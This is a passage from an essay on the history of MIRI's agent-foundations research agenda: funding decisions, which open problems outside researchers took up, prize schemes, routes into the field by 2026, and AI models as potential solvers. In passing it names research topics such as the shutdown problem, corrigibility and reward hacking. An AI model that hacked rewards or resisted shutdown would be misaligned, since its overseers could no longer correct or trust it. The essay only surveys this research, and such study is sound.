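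One commenter objected that Christiano's alternative might look better only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano answered that his approach was easier to criticize because it was more concrete, down to code and pseudocode. He had given exact definitions of what a person would conclude after long reflection, and people had argued about whether those definitions captured human values. Yudkowsky's older idea, that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, was too vague for people to argue about in this way. A precisely stated problem can therefore attract more objections than a vague one without being worse.

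The same commenter pointed out that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favored an approach based on it. They had also just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a competing list of problems stated in machine learning terms. Another commenter replied that they could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving away from it. Christiano was also the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. The advisers' preferences could well have influenced their views on relevance, but those preferences cannot explain why the outside professors found the theorems easy.

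Another reader complained that the research had no feedback from experiments, and promised to pay more attention when a theory paper proposed an experiment that could disprove its theory. Dewey suggested that a good theory of logical uncertainty might help predict how AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, could fail, since AlphaGo in effect estimates the result of a calculation too long to carry out. A successful prediction would have given outsiders evidence they could judge without sharing MIRI's intuitions.

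### Logical induction and the grant of 2017

In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to support MIRI beyond another two or three years without a stronger case for the research, but in October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes this as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. The $1.25 million a year was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and the increase depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere.

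Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. It had made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and highly regarded in the field. Nobody of that standing had previously been as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

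Unlike the two earlier papers, *Logical Induction* offered a single definition from which many long-sought properties follow, and an expert could appreciate that without accepting MIRI's reasons for wanting those properties. Even so, Open Philanthropy changed its mind largely because of one anonymous reviewer, and it wrote that it would not generally make such a grant on that basis alone. When it awarded MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, it saw the pros and cons much as before and had a committee set the amount.

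## Who contributed to which problems, and why

Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged MIRI's answers, but MIRI had also invited outsiders to offer their own. By 2026, outsiders had published work on most of the problems, though they often answered a different question from the one MIRI had posed.

| Problem | Outside contributors | Field | Whose formulation they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | Wyeth and Hutter; Meulemans and colleagues | Theory of AIXI; reinforcement learning | Hutter's, which they extended |
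| Counterfactuals | MacAskill; Schwarz; Neal | Philosophy | The academic debate's |
| Programs that read each other's code | Duclaux and colleagues; Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer; Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Computer science, game theory | MIRI's (Duclaux); simulation or ordinary code (the others) |
| Logical uncertainty | Mercier and colleagues | Philosophy | Putnam's and Gaifman's |
| Löbian obstacle | Weaver | Mathematics | MIRI's |
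| Corrigibility and shutdown | Holtman; Nayebi; Thornley; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Computer science, philosophy | MIRI's list (Holtman, Nayebi); a shorter list (Thornley); their own (Hadfield-Menell) |
| Operator modeling | Skalse and Abate; Kim and colleagues | Machine learning | Ng and Russell's, from 2000 |
| Ambiguity identification | Plaut and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | Learning theory, reinforcement learning | Their own |
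| Informed oversight | The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and entrants to its contest | AI alignment | ARC's |
| Impact measures | Krakovna and colleagues; Turner and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Their own |
| Mild optimization | *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* | Reinforcement learning | MIRI's quantilizer |
| Ontology identification; self-trust with probabilities; human imitation; environmental goals; conservative concepts | None found | | |

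The table lists the main outside work from the earlier sections. It omits papers that MIRI staff co-wrote and people with a formal role at MIRI, such as Ramana Kumar. Some of the outside contributors still had links to MIRI or its work. Weaver had attended a MIRI workshop, and Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before he founded ARC. MIRI's 2018 fundraising post lists Joar Skalse and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant as co-authors of a forthcoming paper.

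The table cannot show who tried a problem and gave up, or why people chose the problems they worked on. "None found" may also mean that people studied the question under another name. For example, many researchers study how to fool classifiers. Their work is relevant to conservative concepts, but they did not get the question from MIRI.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey from the Australian National University, gives a similar picture for the early years. It lists corrigibility and value specification in several institutions' agendas, but places agents that are physically part of their world among the problems that had received less attention. It also cites work that extends Hutter's AIXI to self-modification, self-duplication and decision theory. Researchers who already knew AIXI could start from its definitions and did not need any from MIRI.

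### Formal problems that drew few outsiders

If a formal statement decided who could contribute, outsiders would have gathered around the formal problems. They did not do so consistently:

| | Few or no outsiders | More outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Largely formal | Löbian obstacle; logical uncertainty since 2016; self-trust with probabilities; quantilizers | Programs that read each other's code; the shutdown problem; operator modeling; ambiguity identification |
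| Largely informal | Naturalized induction; ontology identification; environmental goals; conservative concepts | Counterfactuals; impact measures; informed oversight |

Logical uncertainty is the hardest case for the claim that well-defined problems attract outside researchers. It has had a complete definition since 2016, and Everitt and his co-authors called the result impressive, but few people outside MIRI's circle have built on it. Researchers still don't agree on a definition of "impact", yet two separate groups produced penalties for it within three years of the 2016 agenda. ARC's contest on a question that still has no formal definition drew 197 proposals.

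Formality had more influence on which question outsiders answered. Weaver, Holtman, Nayebi and Duclaux's group started from exact definitions or written criteria from MIRI or its workshops, so readers can compare their results with what MIRI had asked for. Holtman's follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), contains proofs, two toy worlds and a formal model of an agent that accepts changes to its goals, and then discusses the gap between the model and reality. Where MIRI had only an example and an intuition, as with informed oversight and impact, outsiders first had to write their own version of the problem. The off-switch game is an exception, because Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues could have used the 2015 list of criteria but preferred their own question.

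### The same topics in "Concrete Problems"

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out a few weeks before the 2016 agenda. The paper covers five problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to changes in the data. In a chart, MIRI matches all but safe exploration to topics in its own agendas, though some of the matches are rough. For example, it pairs side effects with impact measures and scalable oversight with informed oversight.

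Taylor and colleagues themselves call "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" "more concrete" than either of MIRI's agendas. It is no more formal, since it also lacks an exact definition of a side effect, but it suggests experiments readers could try. For side effects, it proposes building a toy world with a simple task, such as moving a block, and obstacles such as vases, then testing whether an agent learns to avoid the obstacles without being told to. Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind soon tested agents in grid worlds with vases.

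MIRI wrote that its 2014 agenda started with the least understood problems, whereas *Concrete Problems* started with those most applicable to current systems, because they were "the easiest to connect to existing work by the AI research community". In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had required that few others be working on a problem. Taylor and colleagues likewise said that they spent less time on areas with existing research programs to build on. Few outsiders were therefore equipped to work on the problems MIRI selected, however well it stated them.

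This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording, because the organizations also had very different reputations. A machine learning researcher risked little by working on a list from Google Brain. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem and others afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI.

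### Relevance, credit and shared background

Many machine learning researchers doubted that the more theoretical problems were relevant to deep learning. In its October 2016 Q&A, MIRI reported that Stuart Russell's group was interested in value learning and corrigibility, and that DeepMind had collaborated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on corrigibility. MIRI reported much less outside interest in its decision theory work, which no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed.

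The division has lasted. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found only two company papers on "safety by design", a category that includes both research like that in the 2014 agenda and attempts to prove AI systems safe. In autumn 2026, Aaron Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers the off-switch game and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but does not list logical uncertainty or self-trust among its topics.

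Relevance cannot be the whole explanation, though. According to comments on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, the 2016 agenda was for a scenario in which advanced AI arrives soon and is not much more principled than deep learning. Environmental goals and conservative concepts come from that agenda and still attracted no contributors. Conversely, philosophers have written about Newcomb's problem for decades without caring whether it is useful for deep learning.

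Academic credit explains some of what is left. Soares (2018), in *2018 update*, complained that AI had no venue for a paper whose message was "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", and apologized that his own academic papers had poorly explained what he had been confused about. Finished theorems did get published. The HOL paper appeared at a conference on theorem proving and the work on reflective oracles at a leading AI conference, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) mentions papers at three more meetings. An academic could therefore publish a proof about a well-defined problem, but would have had more trouble publishing a better definition of a vague one, and several of the 2014 boxes were requests for such definitions.

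MIRI was limited less by money than by a shortage of people it considered suitable. In 2017 it raised about $5.8 million and spent just under $2.1 million. Soares wrote that for its older agenda MIRI had required an "extremely close fit" on research taste, and had known how to speed up the work only with an unusual kind of mathematician. Newer projects, which involved writing software, were easier to hire for because they seemed to "give out [their] own guideposts".

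If hiring required such a close fit, the published problems probably left out much of what a newcomer needed to know. Soares said he repeatedly met "deep misunderstandings" among people who had read MIRI's papers and tried to infer why it had written them. He had earlier said that his trouble with Open Philanthropy came partly from overestimating how many concepts they shared. Yet in the same Q&A he said that MIRI had probably spent too much time that year writing up results and proposals. MIRI relied on workshops, such as the one that produced the research on modal agents, to pass on what the published problems left out.

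The original pattern was already visible in 2016, so MIRI's later secrecy cannot have caused it. In February 2017, MIRI was still using its newsletter to direct readers to a new open problem about logical priors and to advertise summer internships. During that year it began to withhold more of its results, and in November 2018 Soares announced that most of its research would stay private by default. He argued, among other reasons, that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to consider this risk first. He expected the policy to make it harder to attract and evaluate newcomers and to work with outsiders who cared about the same questions.

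The policy also left outsiders unsure which problems were still open. In the same post, Soares mentioned that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem". He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", so anyone then working on the problem had to guess whether to continue.

Researchers on the 2016 agenda left even sooner. MIRI's July 2017 newsletter announced the departure of Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors. MIRI reduced its work on the agenda that year because it had found the problems "less obviously tractable" than its others. By 2018, few people at MIRI were still working on them.

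The table best fits the explanation that outsiders took up problems they could work on with the tools of their own fields. Game theorists could analyze programs that read each other's code, philosophers could argue about Newcomb's problem, and reinforcement learning researchers could train agents to avoid side effects such as breaking vases. Their fields also gave them journals, colleagues and a reason to care about the problems. The Löbian obstacle is at least as precise as any of these problems, but it belongs to provability logic, a small field with no tradition of designing agents. But relevance, credit and background knowledge overlap so much that a dozen or so problems are too few to separate their effects.

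### Five million dollars in prizes

MIRI considered offering prizes for open technical questions to attract people without hiring them. In 2016, Soares told Open Philanthropy that MIRI would fund these prizes with any money beyond a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years' reserves. It wanted to spend $5 million on them, ten times the grant it received that year.

A prize needs a way to decide who has won, and a proof is enough if the problem has a complete formal statement. Once someone had fixed the proof system, a sponsor could have offered a prize for proving what bounded FairBot and CupodBot do against each other, without needing a judge. A prize for naturalized induction would have needed a panel to decide whether a proposed score was the right one.

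A prize for the Löbian obstacle would have caused a different problem. Parametric polymorphism arguably met the wording of the 2014 box before MIRI published it, so someone could have claimed the prize on the first day. MIRI would then have had to pay for an answer it found unsatisfactory or refuse for reasons it could not yet explain, and entrants would have had good reason to distrust either the prize or the problem.

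ARC's contest later showed that a prize can work without a formal criterion. It rewarded progress as well as solutions, but ARC's researchers had to read and judge every entry. MIRI had to choose between narrow questions whose answers were easy to judge and the questions it cared about most, whose answers would take a lot of work to judge.

### Ways in, as of 2026

Today's newcomers usually start with a mentor or a course rather than a list of problems. In late 2024, Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* advertised for people to work on tiling for ten hours a week from January to April. He had no funding and knew of nobody else still working on tiling. He suspected that others had left partly because they expected advanced AI soon and the results were far from practical use.

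A reader asked whether the project needed mathematical or philosophical skill. Demski answered that he had set out several subgoals that people could approach as mathematics, but that new tiling theorems needed new ideas, which took philosophical skill. He also said that many results and ideas were unpublished, so he had to explain them to people himself.

Four people joined the project, according to *understanding trust project update*. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, although Demski had drafted the paper before the project began. The weekly meetings have continued, and anyone can ask to join. Demski has since found funding for 2025 and 2026.

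Iliad, which runs events on the mathematics of alignment, also offers more organized routes into the field. In March 2026 it held a five-day conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University for about 35 people, with decision theory and logical induction among the topics. Its broader annual conference attracts more than 100 people. Iliad also teaches a short introductory course that includes agent foundations, and its autumn fellowship offers $6,000 a month for travel and housing. It selects applicants by "estimated mathematical strength", which is much easier for outsiders to test than research taste.

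In Britain, the research group Dovetail has a ten-week fellowship open to anyone from keen undergraduates to postdocs. Academics also have more places to do such work. Vincent Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* presents two groups at Carnegie Mellon whose subjects include what agency means and whether it is a good way of thinking about AI.

The field is still small. A review quoted in *AI for agent foundations etc* lists eight people under agent foundations, including Demski. The mainstream route pays better. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS offers $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. Demski has also been a mentor at MATS, and many of the fellowship's mentors come from the leading AI companies.

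MIRI is no longer the obvious place to apply, since it announced a turn towards policy and public outreach (MIRI, 2024). In a debate at Iliad's conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

### AI systems as outsiders

Most of the obstacles that kept people away do not affect AI systems, which don't need a salary, a journal to publish in or a reputation. An AI system still needs a problem it can work on, and others need some way to check its answer. A formal statement and a success criterion therefore matter more for AI systems than they did for people.

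Problems that have both are now within reach of language models. These models can solve major open problems in many fields, as Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields medallists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. *1st August 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes ten that an internal OpenAI model solved. There had been no progress on the main result for any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each and published versions of the solutions for the proof checker Lean. At $2,000 each, the $5 million MIRI had in mind for prizes would pay for 2,500 attempts.

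Willison points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this difficulty by giving every model the same 68 open problems, with $300 for each. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so nobody needs to judge the answer. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

AI systems have also started doing mathematics that alignment researchers want. Clark (October 2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that the start-up Resolution had used AI agents to formalize a classic theorem, the resolution of singularities, for research on how neural networks generalize. The job took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. But the theorem already had a proof, and the agents followed a 112-page plan that a researcher had drawn up from the existing literature with the help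 of agents.

The closest case to MIRI's own problems is the match between bounded FairBot and CupodBot. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code that confirmed the result, but the question was already exact. Experience with less exact questions is discouraging. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a researcher in the field compares the models to an improved search engine, saying they find known facts and can sometimes combine a few into a dense proof, but are "almost always useless" for anything novel. Someone still testing the newest models later replied that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

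Many of the 2014 boxes call for something new because they ask what the right formal question is. The mathematicians behind First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, similarly said that most research consists of working out what the question is rather than solving well-specified problems, a point that Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) calls crucial.

Self-trust shows what could go wrong if people handed such a problem to AI systems too early. A system asked for a theorem that an agent will never want to modify itself could produce hundreds, each with different assumptions, and Lean would accept every valid proof. Lean would also accept the first theorem in *Understanding Trust*, which even Demski and his co-authors found unsatisfying. Someone would still have to read the assumptions and decide which theorems, if any, were about trust.
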